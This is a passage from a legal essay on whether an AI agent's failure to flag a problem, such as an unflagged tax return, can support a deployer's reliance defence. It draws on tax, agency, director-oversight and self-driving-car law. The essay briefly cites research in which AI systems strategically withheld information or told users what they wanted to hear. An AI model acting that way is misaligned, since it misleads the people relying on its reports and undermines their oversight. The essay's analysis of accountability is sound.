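The court said that this duty does not require taxpayers to redo the preparer's work, and it assumed that someone who made a reasonable effort to check for missing income but still overlooked some might escape the penalty. Woodsum had not shown that he made such an effort. He couldn't remember how long he had spent on the return or which items he had discussed, and he hadn't compared the return with the forms. The missing payment would have appeared on its own line as the third-largest long-term gain on the return. The court contrasted this with an earlier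 case in which the error appeared only on a worksheet, and the taxpayer would have had to trace the figures in detail to find it.

*Whitsett v. Commissioner* (2017) also concerned a large sum missing from a return, but this time the U.S. Tax Court excused the taxpayer, a doctor who had sold shares for $1.7 million. She had sent in the form to sell them in December 2011, but the cheque was dated January 2012, and one of the accompanying documents gave a payment date in 2011 but a tax year of 2012. She sent everything to her longtime tax preparer and asked him about it. He wrongly decided that the gain belonged to 2011. He told her he had filed her 2011 return electronically, though the tax authority never received it, and he left the gain off her 2012 return because he thought he had already reported it.

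The government argued that a preparer who made so many mistakes could not be competent. The court replied that a taxpayer needs this defence only when the adviser has made a mistake, and that mistakes the taxpayer didn't know about can't be used afterwards to prove incompetence. The doctor had good reason to trust her preparer. He had run a tax business for years, specialised in doctors' returns, and his work for her had never led to a serious challenge from the tax authority. His advice also made her pay tax a year earlier than necessary, which the court took as proof that she had followed it in good faith.

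The doctor's 2012 return and the Woodsums' return both left out a large gain, and someone who saw only the returns could not tell why. The doctor's preparer had left hers out because of a judgement he explained to her, while the Woodsums could not show that anyone had made a judgement about theirs. Someone who sees only an unflagged return from an AI agent, such as the one that treats the payment from the client's brother as a gift, also can't tell whether the agent made a judgement.

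### The accountants who never mentioned the bonuses

The Woodsums knew that their payment was taxable. A taxpayer who relies on an accountant to spot a difficult point of law seems to have a better argument. A Chicago law firm made that argument in the U.S. Tax Court in *Brinks Gilson & Lione P.C. v. Comm'r* (2016).

The firm was a corporation owned by about 65 of its lawyers. Each year it paid them bonuses that exactly used up its profit, $9.0 million in 2007 and $13.7 million in 2008, and deducted the bonuses as pay. A company can deduct pay for work but not dividends to its owners. The firm later agreed that about $3.5 million of the bonuses over the two years had been dividends. The tax authority wanted penalties of more than $400,000.

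McGladrey, then the fifth-largest public accounting firm in the United States, had prepared both returns. The law firm never asked McGladrey whether it could deduct the full amount of the bonuses, and McGladrey never commented on them. The law firm argued that this silence was advice, because such capable accountants would have raised any problem and the regulations did not require advice to take any particular form.

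The court answered that the regulations are flexible about the form of advice but require it to rest on all the relevant facts, take account of the taxpayer's reasons for acting and avoid unreasonable assumptions. Those requirements make sense only if somebody has communicated something. "Silence cannot qualify as advice", the court said, because nobody can tell whether a silent adviser considered the relevant facts, or thought about the issue at all. The court quoted *Neonatology* for the point that an accountant doesn't give an opinion on every item in a return merely by preparing it.

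The law firm's argument also failed because the firm had given McGladrey wage forms that already described the bonuses as pay. An accountant preparing a return may generally rely on what the client provides, and has only a limited duty to ask questions when something is obviously wrong. The mistake began with the law firm, and McGladrey at most failed to catch it.

The firm also pointed to the tax authority's silence about the bonuses. The authority had audited the firm's 2006 return and sent a letter saying that it would make no changes. The court found no evidence that the auditor had considered the bonuses, or had received enough information to notice them. The lack of any serious challenge had helped the doctor in *Whitsett*, but she used the preparer's clean record to show that he was generally competent, and then pointed to specific advice. The law firm wanted the letter to support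 its treatment of the bonuses. A deployer could similarly cite years without complaints as a reason for choosing an AI agent, but that record would be little evidence of whether the agent had considered a particular payment.

The court in *Brinks* reasoned that the words of the regulation require a communication, and that nobody can know what a silent adviser considered. The second reason may not apply to an AI agent, even where the first does. An agent often leaves a log of the files it opened and the steps it took, so a deployer may be able to find out what it considered. If the log contains the agent's analysis of the brother's payment, the deployer has something better than silence to rely on, provided that the log is accurate and somebody could have read it. If the log doesn't mention the payment's treatment, the court's objection applies in full.

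### Lawyers in the background

Some defendants in fraud cases admit that no lawyer advised them that their conduct was legal, but try to show the jury that lawyers were involved and didn't object.

Fabrice Tourre worked at Goldman Sachs on a complex investment linked to mortgages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, brought a case over the role that Paulson, an investor betting against the investment, played in choosing what went into it. Tourre conceded that he could not satisfy the four requirements in *Markowski*, but he still wanted to show that lawyers had reviewed the documents. He also wanted to show that a colleague with legal training, who was responsible for dealing with the lawyers about disclosure, had never felt the need to raise Paulson's role with him.

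In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Tourre* (2013), the trial judge, Katherine Forrest, would not let Tourre emphasise any of this. She thought jurors could easily assume that a lawyer who attends a meeting has "blessed" everything about the deal. Tourre would then get the benefit of the defence without proving any part of it. He could still show that many people had worked on the deal and that he wasn't mainly responsible for it. Witnesses could also say who had received a document and what their jobs were.

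Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, made a similar attempt at his criminal trial. A jury found that he had taken billions of dollars of customers' money, much of it through his trading firm, Alameda. He wanted to testify that lawyers had been involved in four matters, and the judge first heard this testimony without the jury. He then allowed Bankman-Fried to tell the jury about one of them, FTX's policies on keeping and deleting documents. The Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026) upheld his decision to exclude the other three:

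- Lawyers had helped to set up an Alameda subsidiary and a payment agreement between Alameda and FTX. Bankman-Fried couldn't recall discussing with them what the subsidiary's bank account was for, or whether Alameda could spend customers' deposits.
- Lawyers had arranged loans from Alameda to him and other executives. He had not told them that the money came from FTX's customers.
- Lawyers had drafted FTX's terms of service. He couldn't recall discussing any particular provision with them.

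In all three matters, nobody disputed that the lawyers lacked some of the relevant facts. They had drafted ordinary company documents and hadn't objected to a use of them that they didn't know about. The court thought the testimony would have shown little about Bankman-Fried's good faith and could have given his conduct a "misplaced air of legality".

The decision is narrow. Appeals courts give trial judges broad discretion over evidence, and the Second Circuit considered only whether this judge had abused his. The judge himself had accepted that lawyers' involvement might have a real bearing on a defendant's intentions. The ruling doesn't settle what would happen if the lawyers had known where the money was coming from and had still said nothing.

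The First Circuit's *United States v. SpineFrontier, Inc.* (2025) comes closer to that question. Aditya Humad was the chief financial officer of a company that made spinal surgery devices. Prosecutors accused him of bribing surgeons to use its products by paying them for consulting work they hadn't done. A law firm had written letters saying the consulting agreements were legal, on the assumption that the surgeons would do real work for a fair price and that their pay wouldn't depend on how much business they brought in. Humad planned to argue, without revealing what the lawyers had told him, that their presence or involvement tended to show his good faith.

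The appeal was about whether this argument would force the company to give up the confidentiality of its conversations with the lawyers. The court said that depended on what Humad meant. He might argue that he was less likely to have meant to break the law because he knew that the company had hired a law firm to set up the scheme and deal with any problems. He could argue this without revealing anything the lawyers said, and the jury wouldn't have to assume that they approved of anything. Or he might suggest that the lawyers were "in the room" while the scheme was running. That helps him only if the jury infers that they approved of how he ran it, and it would be unfair to let him suggest this unless prosecutors could find out how much the lawyers knew. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to work out which argument Humad was making.

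A deployer could defend itself by pointing to its decision to use an AI agent, or to the agent's silence in a particular case. A tax firm accused of deliberately helping clients to cheat could point out that it had paid for software that flags doubtful items, which a dishonest firm would be unlikely to buy. That is some evidence of the firm's intentions, whatever the agent did with any particular return. But if the firm says that the agent examined the disputed return and found no problems, the other side can fairly ask to see what the agent was given, how the firm had configured it and what its log contains.

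### Can a failure to object show good faith?

Defence lawyers think courts have been too suspicious. *The defense of involvement — as opposed to advice — of counsel* (Reuters Legal News, March 2024) argues that a lawyer's role is to warn a client whose plan is illegal. A court should therefore, it says, admit evidence of the lawyer's involvement when the lawyer was fully aware of the plan and deliberately didn't object. A limiting instruction could stop jurors from reading too much into the evidence, and prosecutors could cross-examine the defendant about how much the lawyer knew.

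An adviser's silence can be evidence that she saw no problem. Suppose a company's lawyer attends meetings about a customer rebate scheme, reads the contract and corrects two of its three clauses. A manager would naturally conclude that she saw nothing illegal in the third clause. If she would probably have objected to an illegal clause, her silence is a reason to think the clause was legal, and a stronger one if she had a duty to warn.

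But suppose the manager knows, and the lawyer doesn't, that some of the rebates will go to the customers' purchasing staff. The lawyer behaves exactly as before, but her silence now gives him no reason to think the payments are legal. The three excluded matters in *Bankman-Fried* were like this. The word "purposely" in the defence lawyers' proposal also matters, because a lawyer can purposely stay silent about a problem only if she has noticed it. In *Brinks*, nobody could show that the accountants had noticed the problem.

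Kasner and Drylewski (2016), in *Refocusing the Reliance on Counsel Defense in Securities Fraud Actions*, defend executives who honestly don't know what the lawyers have missed. They imagine an executive who signs an annual report after the company's lawyers have approved it. He has given the lawyers no information himself, but he knows the company has procedures for keeping them informed and has no reason to think the procedures have failed. Under a strict reading of *Markowski* he has no defence, because he did not make full disclosure. Kasner and Drylewski would instead ask whether he honestly believed the lawyers had what they needed. They quote Justice Scalia, who wrote in a different kind of case that anyone who relies on an expert's opinion also relies on the expert to decide how much time the question deserves.

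This is a persuasive account of fraud, because fraud depends on what the executive intended, and he can be honestly mistaken about what the lawyers knew. It helps less where the legal test is whether someone was careful, because an honest belief can still be careless. Scalia was also writing about an expert who had given an opinion. It is reasonable to trust that a lawyer who answered a question looked into it far enough, but that doesn't show that she looked into a question she never answered.

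Courts also worry that defendants will use silence to get around the rules on advice. In March 2024 the judge in New York's criminal case against Donald Trump refused to let him rely on his lawyers' silent presence. According to Reuters Legal News, the judge accepted that such a defence might exist in theory, but thought Trump was trying to use the advice-of-counsel defence without its obligations. Lawyers disagree about whether *SpineFrontier* has changed much. Anello and Albert (2026), in *When an Executive’s Defense May Waive Company Privilege*, think it may help answer the more sceptical decisions, while the law firm McGuireWoods called its commentary *Circuit Court Recognizes Criminal Defense That Seems Too Good to Be True*.

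The defence lawyers have the stronger argument about the fully informed adviser, but its practical use is limited. To rely on the adviser's silence, a defendant must show what the adviser knew and that the adviser had considered the point. A defendant who can prove both will often also have an email or a note to rely on.

### Five conditions, and an AI agent that raised no flag

None of these cases gives a complete test for when silence can carry weight, but together they suggest that an adviser's silence deserves some if the adviser:

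1. knew the relevant facts, including what the client intended to do;
2. had been asked about the point;
3. was competent to deal with it;
4. considered it and reached a view;
5. was independent of the client's interest in the answer.

An AI agent may know the facts well, since the tax firm can give it the client's whole file, and the log may show which documents it opened. But the Woodsums' preparers had scanned the crucial form and still left the payment out, so access to a document is weak evidence that the agent took it into account. The agent may also lack a fact that isn't in any document. If an accountant at the firm knows that the client's brother owns the business where the client works, and nobody puts this in the file, then the agent, like FTX's lawyers, hasn't been told. The firm can't rely on the agent's silence about a fact that the firm held back, even by accident.

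Whether anyone asked the agent depends on how the firm set it up. A standing instruction to flag anything doubtful is more than the Chicago law firm gave McGladrey, but it is still general, like the Woodsums' instruction to include all their income. In the Woodsums' case, the court treated the preparers' silence as a failure to follow that instruction. The firm could do better by having the agent answer specific questions for every return, such as whether any payment described as a gift came from someone connected with the client's employer. Even if a recorded "no" were wrong, a court could examine it as an answer.

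Competence looks easier to prove. In *Whitsett*, the court judged the preparer by what the taxpayer knew when she relied on him, so one bad return wouldn't show that the firm was wrong to trust the agent. The firm would point to test results and past seasons, but it would need evidence that the agent can recognise which of its returns are wrong. An AI agent can be very good at preparing returns and still lack this ability, without which its silence has no value. A firm that had found several serious errors in unflagged returns and carried on as before could not argue, as the doctor did, that it was unaware of its adviser's mistakes.

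The hardest part is showing that the agent considered the point and reached a view, because an agent that carries on by default may have done neither. A deployer could argue that an agent reaches a conclusion about each item it assesses when it compares its confidence with an escalation threshold, but this doesn't cover issues the agent failed to identify. For example, the agent may be highly confident that it copied the brother's payment into the right box without considering whether the payment was wages.

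Another problem is that the tax regulation refers to the analysis or conclusion of "a person", which an AI agent is not in law. A court might accept that the accountancy firm had adopted the agent's conclusion as its own, but if nobody at the firm read the return, it is hard to say when the firm did so. Like the doctor in *Whitsett*, the client may have hired a reputable preparer and handed over every document. But if the brother's payment turns out to be wages and the tax authority seeks a penalty, the client will need to show reliance on somebody's judgement about the payment, when perhaps nobody made one.

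Courts mention the independence requirement least often. *SEC v. Reserve* (2012), a trial court order from the Southern District of New York, states that the lawyer "must be disinterested and independent". An AI agent has no fee to protect, but the firm that relies on its silence also controls how readily it flags problems. If the firm raises the threshold for flagging when its accountants are busy, it has partly produced the silence it wants to rely on. The provider has an interest too, since customers dislike a product that constantly interrupts them. A second AI agent reviewing the first one's returns would help only if the firm hadn't tuned it to stay quiet as well.

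On this evidence, a deployer will seldom be able to present a missing flag as advice. It may do better to treat flagging instead as part of its own system for catching mistakes. The regulations on reasonable cause leave room for this. As the U.S. Tax Court noted in *Woodsum*, they suggest that a company may be excused for a factual error in figures from its various divisions if it had reasonable internal controls designed to find such errors. The rule on delegation in *Markowski* also supports this approach, since it lets a senior officer rely on someone who has been given a job until there is reason to think the job isn't getting done.

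Neither rule was written for AI agents, and neither helps with a duty like Boyle's, which reasonable reliance doesn't discharge. But under both, the tax firm can try to defend itself with evidence, such as how many errors accountants found when they read a sample of the unflagged returns. A firm that has never read any will find it difficult to show that its control was reasonable. It will also find it difficult to claim that it had no reason to know of a problem if it set up its process so that nobody would read those returns.

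## When the helper has a duty to speak up

Silence is better evidence when the silent person had a duty to speak. If a surveyor hired to inspect a roof reports no serious fault, the buyer can reasonably infer that he found none, because a surveyor who hid one could be held liable. The buyer can't infer anything about the roof from a neighbour's silence. The accountants who never mentioned the Chicago law firm's bonuses had only a limited duty to ask questions. Other helpers have to report what they find and face legal consequences if they don't.

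### What a legal agent must report

In the United States, section 8.11 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of agency law, requires every legal agent to make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the legal agent knows or should know, if the principal would want them or if they matter to the legal agent's work. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, adds that the legal agent has the burden of showing that it disclosed enough, and that it must sometimes ask the principal to clarify an unclear instruction. The principal can agree to be told less, and the legal agent need not reveal what it must keep secret for someone else.

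Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of that *Restatement*, gives an example in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (2003). An art collector, Isabella, hires Bernard to buy land for a museum. Before the sale goes through, Bernard learns that a woman called Maisie has a lien on the land (a claim on it as security for a debt) that isn't in the public records. He says nothing, and Isabella buys the land. Bernard has broken his duty and is liable for her loss, because she could have withdrawn or offered less if he had told her.

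Bernard might keep quiet even though silence could cost him money, because he earns his commission only if the sale goes ahead, and Isabella may never find out. DeMott adds that some principals tell their legal agents, or hint, that they would rather not hear bad news. So a duty to speak makes silence more reassuring in general, but it helps least with the facts that would stop a deal.

An AI agent earns no commission, but a deployer that raises the threshold for flagging problems during the busy season is also telling the agent that it would rather not hear about them.

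### When the helper's knowledge counts as the principal's

Bernard's silence has a second consequence for Isabella. Section 5.03 of the *Restatement* treats a principal as knowing what its legal agent knows, if the fact matters to the legal agent's duties. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge. Because Bernard knew about the lien, Isabella takes the land subject to it, as she would if she had known about it herself. This is true even if she can prove that he never told her.

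The rule also applies to ordinary consumers. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which homeowners hired roofers, who bought and opened packs of shingles. The manufacturer had printed its terms on the wrapping, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration instead of court. The homeowners said they had not known about the terms. The court held that the roofers had notice of the terms and that the homeowners therefore did too.

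Imputed knowledge includes what a legal agent has reason to know. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent called Dora sees small piles of sawdust around a building and knows they are a sign of termites. She doesn't look further because she doesn't want to delay the sale. The law still treats the seller as having reason to know about the termites. Otherwise, legal agents would have a reason to ignore warning signs. If Dora never inspects the building at all, she has no knowledge to impute. But a seller who owed the buyer an inspection, and left it to Dora, has failed in his own duty.

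Section 5.04 makes an exception for disloyal legal agents. If the landowner bribes Bernard to hide the lien, Bernard is working for the other side, and Isabella is not treated as knowing what he knew. Loewenstein (2013), in *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement*, describes the exception as covering only conduct "entirely adverse to the principal". Bernard's wish for his commission doesn't qualify, since he was still getting Isabella the land she wanted. The exception also doesn't help a principal who knowingly keeps the benefit of what the legal agent did, and it can't be used against an innocent third party who dealt with the legal agent in good faith.

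Legislatures can override the rule. In Washington State's statute on property brokers, *Imputed knowledge and notice* provides that a principal does not have knowledge of facts that only its legal agent knew, unless they agree otherwise in writing.

### Does a deployer know what its AI agent knows?

Suppose the tax firm's AI agent finds a document showing that the client's brother owns the business where the client works. The agent estimates a 70% chance that the brother's payment to the client was a gift. The firm has told it to flag a judgment only when its confidence is below 60%, so it raises no flag, but it records the document and its estimate in its log. The payment turns out to be wages. Can the firm say that it didn't know about the brother?

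As worded, section 5.03 doesn't apply to AI systems. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software is not a person. Whether a court would extend the rule to software depends on the rule's purpose.

Many courts explain the rule that imputes a legal agent's knowledge to the principal by the agent's duty to pass on what it knows, which the law presumes it fulfilled. An AI agent has no such duty, so on this explanation the rule wouldn't cover it. But DeMott points out that the explanation doesn't fit the cases, because courts impute knowledge even when the principal proves that the legal agent kept quiet, and even when the principal had told it to. She prefers an explanation based on control, since the principal chooses the legal agent, gives the instructions and sets the rewards.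 If ignorance were an excuse, a principal could keep the deals that turned out well and disown the others.

That reasoning fits the tax firm closely. The firm chose the AI agent, wrote its instructions and set the threshold that left the brother's payment unflagged. A court might not need agency law, since the log is the firm's own record and the firm could have read it. If a court took either approach, the missing flag would not help the firm, and the log would weaken its position.

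It is harder to say what an AI agent knows. Kolt calls this an open scientific question, and nobody can yet reliably establish whether an AI agent accurately reports the information it holds. The AI agent may have opened a 200-page file containing one line about the brother's business without using that line. The idea of reason to know can avoid this problem because it depends on the evidence rather than anyone's state of mind. A court could ask what a competent tax preparer would have concluded from the documents the AI agent opened, just as it would ask what an estate agent should conclude from sawdust.

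The exception for disloyalty would rarely help a deployer. Kolt observes that human legal agents mostly fail their principals through self-interest, while AI agents often fail through lack of competence. But Bernard's principal gets no relief for incompetence. The closest match to the bribe would be an outsider hijacking the AI agent and making it conceal something.

The firm's employees don't raise these puzzles. If an accountant notices that the AI agent has been missing income and doesn't tell the partners, she has probably broken her own duty to inform, and the firm is treated as knowing what she knew. The firm would then have trouble claiming it had no reason to doubt the AI agent.

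### Warnings near the edge of the instructions

Bernard's duty covered facts that mattered to his job. In England, a solicitor can also have a duty to report a risk that lies just outside the job. In *Credit Lyonnais SA v Russell Jones & Walker* (2002), a bank consulted solicitors about a clause that allowed it to end a lease early. The bank lost that right because it had not met one of the clause's conditions, which the solicitors had not warned it about. Mr Justice Laddie said that solicitors need not look for problems outside their instructions, but must report any risk to the client that they become aware of while doing the work. He compared this to a dentist who notices, while treating one tooth, that the next one is decaying, and who must tell the patient as part of the same job.

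*Minkin v Landsberg* (2015) shows where the duty ends. Mrs Minkin and her husband had agreed the financial terms of their divorce, and she hired a solicitor to put them into a form that the court would approve. She later regretted the terms and argued that the solicitor should have warned her against them. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because the solicitor had taken on only the drafting. Lord Justice Jackson said that a solicitor must also give advice that is reasonably incidental to the work, and that how much depends on the client. An experienced businessman doesn't want to pay to hear what he already knows, while an inexperienced client expects a warning about risks that only the solicitor can see.

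These two decisions would make a sensible specification for an AI agent. Suppose the tax firm's AI agent is entering a client's rental income and finds a letter showing that the client is about to miss a deadline for claiming a tax relief. Under the dentist's rule, the agent should briefly mention the letter, even though claiming the relief isn't its task. It need not audit the client's pension. It should also say more to a client who has never filed a return than to a finance director.

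The legal duty stays with the firm. The solicitor's duty arises when the solicitor becomes aware of a risk, so if the firm's AI agent read the letter but its staff did not, the firm could say that nobody was aware of the risk. If the firm had promised the client a carefully prepared return, the client could answer, as with the brother's payment, that a careful accountant would have seen the letter.

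### Boards that left it to managers to report

Company directors rely more than most people on silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, because they meet only a few times a year and learn about the business mainly from the managers they oversee. In two American cases, boards let those managers decide what to tell them.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an American ice cream maker. Listeria, a dangerous bacterium, had contaminated its products, three people had died, and the company had recalled everything it sold. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time for discussing it, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received worrying test results and inspection reports, but the board's minutes didn't mention them, and the directors had heard only good news about food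 safety.

Delaware law makes it hard to hold directors liable for poor oversight. A shareholder has to show bad faith, for example that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for reporting the company's main risks, or ignored the system they had. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court revived it. Safety was critical because the company made only ice cream, and the alleged facts suggested that the board had made no real effort to set up a system for reporting safety risks. The company had followed food regulations and managers had told the board about general operations, but neither fact showed that the board itself was monitoring safety.

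*In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2021) applied the same test to aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board had no regular process for hearing about it. Managers sometimes mentioned safety to the board, but at their own discretion and mostly to reassure it. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that such reports were no substitute for a system, and let the board oversight claim proceed. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Neither court held a trial, so both decisions rest on unproven allegations.

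The tax firm's arrangement resembles Boeing's in that the supervised helper decides what the supervisor hears. But the firm has told its AI agent to flag doubtful items, whereas Blue Bell's board gave its managers no such instruction. An instruction to flag is at least the beginning of a reporting system. Directors must also pay attention to whether their system works, though, and under this arrangement the firm would not find out if the agent stopped flagging items that it should. A fixed rule would come closer to what the Delaware courts wanted. For example, the firm could require a monthly report on errors found in a sample of unflagged returns, even when there are no problems to report.

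### Reading what is in front of you

Even a good reporting system doesn't excuse directors from reading what it delivers. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Australia's companies regulator, ASIC, sued directors of the shopping-centre group Centro over its 2007 accounts. The accounts listed about A$1.5 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. Managers had prepared them, a large accounting firm had audited them, and the directors approved them without being told of any mistake.

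Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia held that the directors had broken their duty of care. They could use experts, but because the law required them to approve the accounts, they had to read and understand the accounts and compare them with what they already knew, which included the debts. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) quotes his description of a "core, irreducible requirement" that directors put themselves in a position to guide and monitor management. But he imposed no fine or ban on the non-executive directors, the part-time board members who are not managers.

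Delaware's statute seems much more lenient toward directors. Section 141(e) of its corporation law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on information and reports from its officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on an outside expert, if the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with care.

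Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on something that somebody has presented to the company. Directors can't rely on a report that nobody gave them, so the statute would be little use to a board in Blue Bell's position. The same problem arises when an AI agent raises no flag. A summary written by the agent might qualify, either as one of the company's records, which the statute lists without saying who must write them, or because an officer checks it and presents it as her own report. Courts haven't settled either point. The statute also doesn't help the tax firm against its clients, because it protects individual directors from claims that they failed the company, not the company from claims by its customers.

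### Star Entertainment: the managers who said nothing

The most recent major case on directors and silent managers ended well for the directors. Star Entertainment ran casinos in Australia and did billions of dollars of business with Suncity, a gambling tour operator with reported criminal links. It also let customers gamble with Chinese bank cards, which the card company prohibited, and misled its own bank about this. ASIC sued eleven directors and executives. Two executives admitted breaches before the trial.

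On 5 March 2026 Justice Lee of the Federal Court found that Star Entertainment's former chief executive, Matthias Bekier, and former chief lawyer, Paula Martin, had broken their duty of care. ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026) reports that their failures included not telling the board about serious problems. Justice Lee dismissed the case against all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC has not appealed that decision. He later fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, and fined Martin A$400,000 and banned her for seven. Bekier and Martin both filed appeals in July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026).

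The directors won largely because the executives had a duty to speak up. Non-executive directors may rely on managers to bring problems to them, unless they have reason to think the managers are dishonest or incompetent. Mondaq's *Missing the red flag* says the question is whether the directors had enough information to make them suspicious. The law firm Ashurst explains in *When Management Fails the Board* that the more clearly ASIC proved the executives had kept things from the board, the weaker its case became that the board should have known.

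Justice Lee also refused to judge the directors by what more questions would have revealed. ASIC had to show that a reasonable director, knowing only what these directors knew, would have asked them. Similarly, a client of the tax firm who complained that nobody had read her return might have to show that a careful firm, knowing what this one knew about its AI agent, would have read it. Showing that a reader would have spotted the mistake wouldn't be enough.

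*Healey* and the Star decision are consistent, because Centro's directors had the accounts in front of them and knew about the debts, while Star's directors lacked facts that other people were bound to give them. Justice Lee was still unimpressed by Star's directors. He found little sign in the minutes that they had asked managers hard questions, and he rejected their complaint that the board papers were too long to absorb.

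In July 2026 the same court decided a case in which the person in charge had the facts. Sprintlaw's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Noumi Limited (No 7)* reports that the former chief executive of Noumi had failed to take reasonable steps about problems with its stock and revenue. He could not leave these problems to the finance team, because what he knew of the business suggested that some of the stock might be unsaleable.

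A deployer would like to be treated as Star's non-executive directors were. It can say that it clearly instructed its AI agent to report problems and that nothing had made it suspicious. This is probably a deployer's best argument under the law of silence, but the comparison is weak in two ways.

Star's directors could rely on managers because the managers owed a duty of their own, and the court has now fined and banned four managers for breaking it. The managers could still be held responsible when the court excused the board. If a court excused the tax firm because its AI agent had kept quiet, there might be nobody left to hold responsible. For that reason, a judge could reasonably expect more checking from the firm than from a board.

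The other weakness concerns trust. Directors may assume that managers are honest and competent until something suggests otherwise. Kolt cites research in which AI systems strategically withheld information or told users what they wanted to hear, and a client's lawyer would say that any deployer should have known about it. The firm could reply that everyone knows managers sometimes lie, and that this general knowledge didn't defeat Star's directors. That reply is fair, but it would fail if the firm had seen its own AI agent miss something.

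Martin had argued that Bekier already knew about some of the matters she failed to report, but the judge did not accept that as an excuse. This matters for designers who have one AI agent prepare a return and another review it, because either agent could leave an item unflagged, assuming the other will deal with it.

Justice Lee also thought AI might help directors get through their papers, as long as boards adopted formal policies and did not use it "in the shadows". Hanrahan quotes him as saying that technology "may assist comprehension, but it cannot displace judgment", and the duty remains personal to the director. A board that read only the pages its AI agent had picked out would still be responsible for missing the Centro debts if they were on another page.

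### Who could owe the duty instead?

An AI agent can be programmed to report problems, but *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that this doesn't give it a legal duty. It has no money to pay damages, no licence to lose and no reputation to protect. Kleinberger (2011) describes agency law as a system of "categories and consequences", in which the label matters because of its legal consequences. Most of those consequences can't apply to an AI agent.

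Programming an AI system to care about money wouldn't solve the problem. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who notes that an AI program with its own resources to protect would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. The programmers would be creating a new conflict of the kind that agency law exists largely to control.

*Agents Aren't Agents* would make the provider the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its AI agents do. In its example, an imaginary company called LitAI uses AI agents to pitch new authors' books to publishers. LitAI is the author's legal agent, so it owes the duty to inform. This approach works well when a customer hires a company to act for her. But the parties can change many of a legal agent's duties by contract, and the paper warns that providers use their terms of service to limit what customers can recover.

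The proposal adds less for the tax firm's clients than it seems to. When the firm acts as their legal agent, it already owes them the duty to inform, which extends to facts it should know. If its AI agent records something a client would want to hear and nobody at the firm reads the record, the firm may have broken that duty itself.

The law firm ZwillGen is more worried about loyalty. In *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), it imagines an adviser who supervises 10,000 accounts run by AI and so can't exercise judgement over any of them. It suggests putting fiduciary duties, the strict duties of loyalty that trustees and lawyers owe, on companies that deploy or build AI systems as substitutes for professionals. American pension law already puts similar duties on anyone with discretion over a pension plan's assets. ZwillGen also suggests widening the definition of a defective product to include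 one designed to put someone else's interests ahead of the user's. A tax product tuned to flag less because customers disliked interruptions might then be defective, even if it worked as its designers intended. But ZwillGen doubts that product law can capture loyalty, because that law developed to stop products from injuring people.

Kolt would build some of the duties into the AI agents. They could tell users about possible conflicts of interest. They could also be required to explain how their actions serve the user, and be presumed disloyal if they can't. Developers could also train them to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often. Kolt would support this with detailed logs and outside audits. The logs would help establish what information an AI agent had when it stayed silent, though its written reasoning may not accurately reflect how it decided.

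All these proposals have to avoid producing too many warnings. A provider that had to pay for every missed flag, and nothing for needless ones, would make its AI agent flag almost everything. The tax firm's accountants would soon approve flags by reflex, as many coders already approve permission requests. The English rule for solicitors avoids this by making the duty to warn depend on what the client already knows and can be expected to see. A duty for providers would need a similar limit, and someone would have to decide how many needless flags are acceptable to prevent one missed flag.

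## Where people may already rely on a machine's silence

In a few fields, legislators and health services have already decided how far people may trust a machine that raises no alarm. A British statute will let a person in the driving seat of a self-driving car stop watching the road. If the car then drives badly without first signalling that person to take over, they will not have committed a driving offence. In Sweden, a trial with more than 100,000 women used a computer's risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram. These are better precedents for a deployer than the cases about silent lawyers and managers, because their designers planned for the machine's silence and considered what would happen if it was wrong.

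### A car that hasn't asked for help

In Great Britain, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* counts a car as travelling autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to step in at once.

The government must first authorise the car. The car must be able to drive itself to an acceptably safe standard and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. Under the Act, ministers must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorisation names the self-driving feature and the places and circumstances in which it may drive, which might be limited to motorways in daylight.

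While an authorised feature is driving, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". If the car needs to hand back control, it issues a transition demand, which tells the user-in-charge to take over by the end of a set time, the transition period. For cars that depend on these demands, the government must write rules designed to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

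- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
- the user has enough time to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime;
- the car gives another signal when the time runs out;
- the car copes safely if the user still hasn't taken over.

In return, Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, protects the user-in-charge from criminal liability for the way the car drives. This protection continues after a transition demand, until the transition period ends. Even then, the user isn't guilty of an offence that results from the car's failure to cope safely without them. If the user takes over when the car has already made a collision unavoidable, they are guilty only if their own careless driving also contributed.

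The user still has some duties. The protection doesn't cover a user who is drunk or has no licence, because those offences don't arise from how the car drives. It also doesn't cover someone who tampers with the car so that it will drive itself outside the authorised area. A new offence applies to a user who switches on the feature when a careful person would have seen that the car was in a dangerous state. But the Act doesn't give the user a general duty to notice, later in the journey, that the car should have asked for help.

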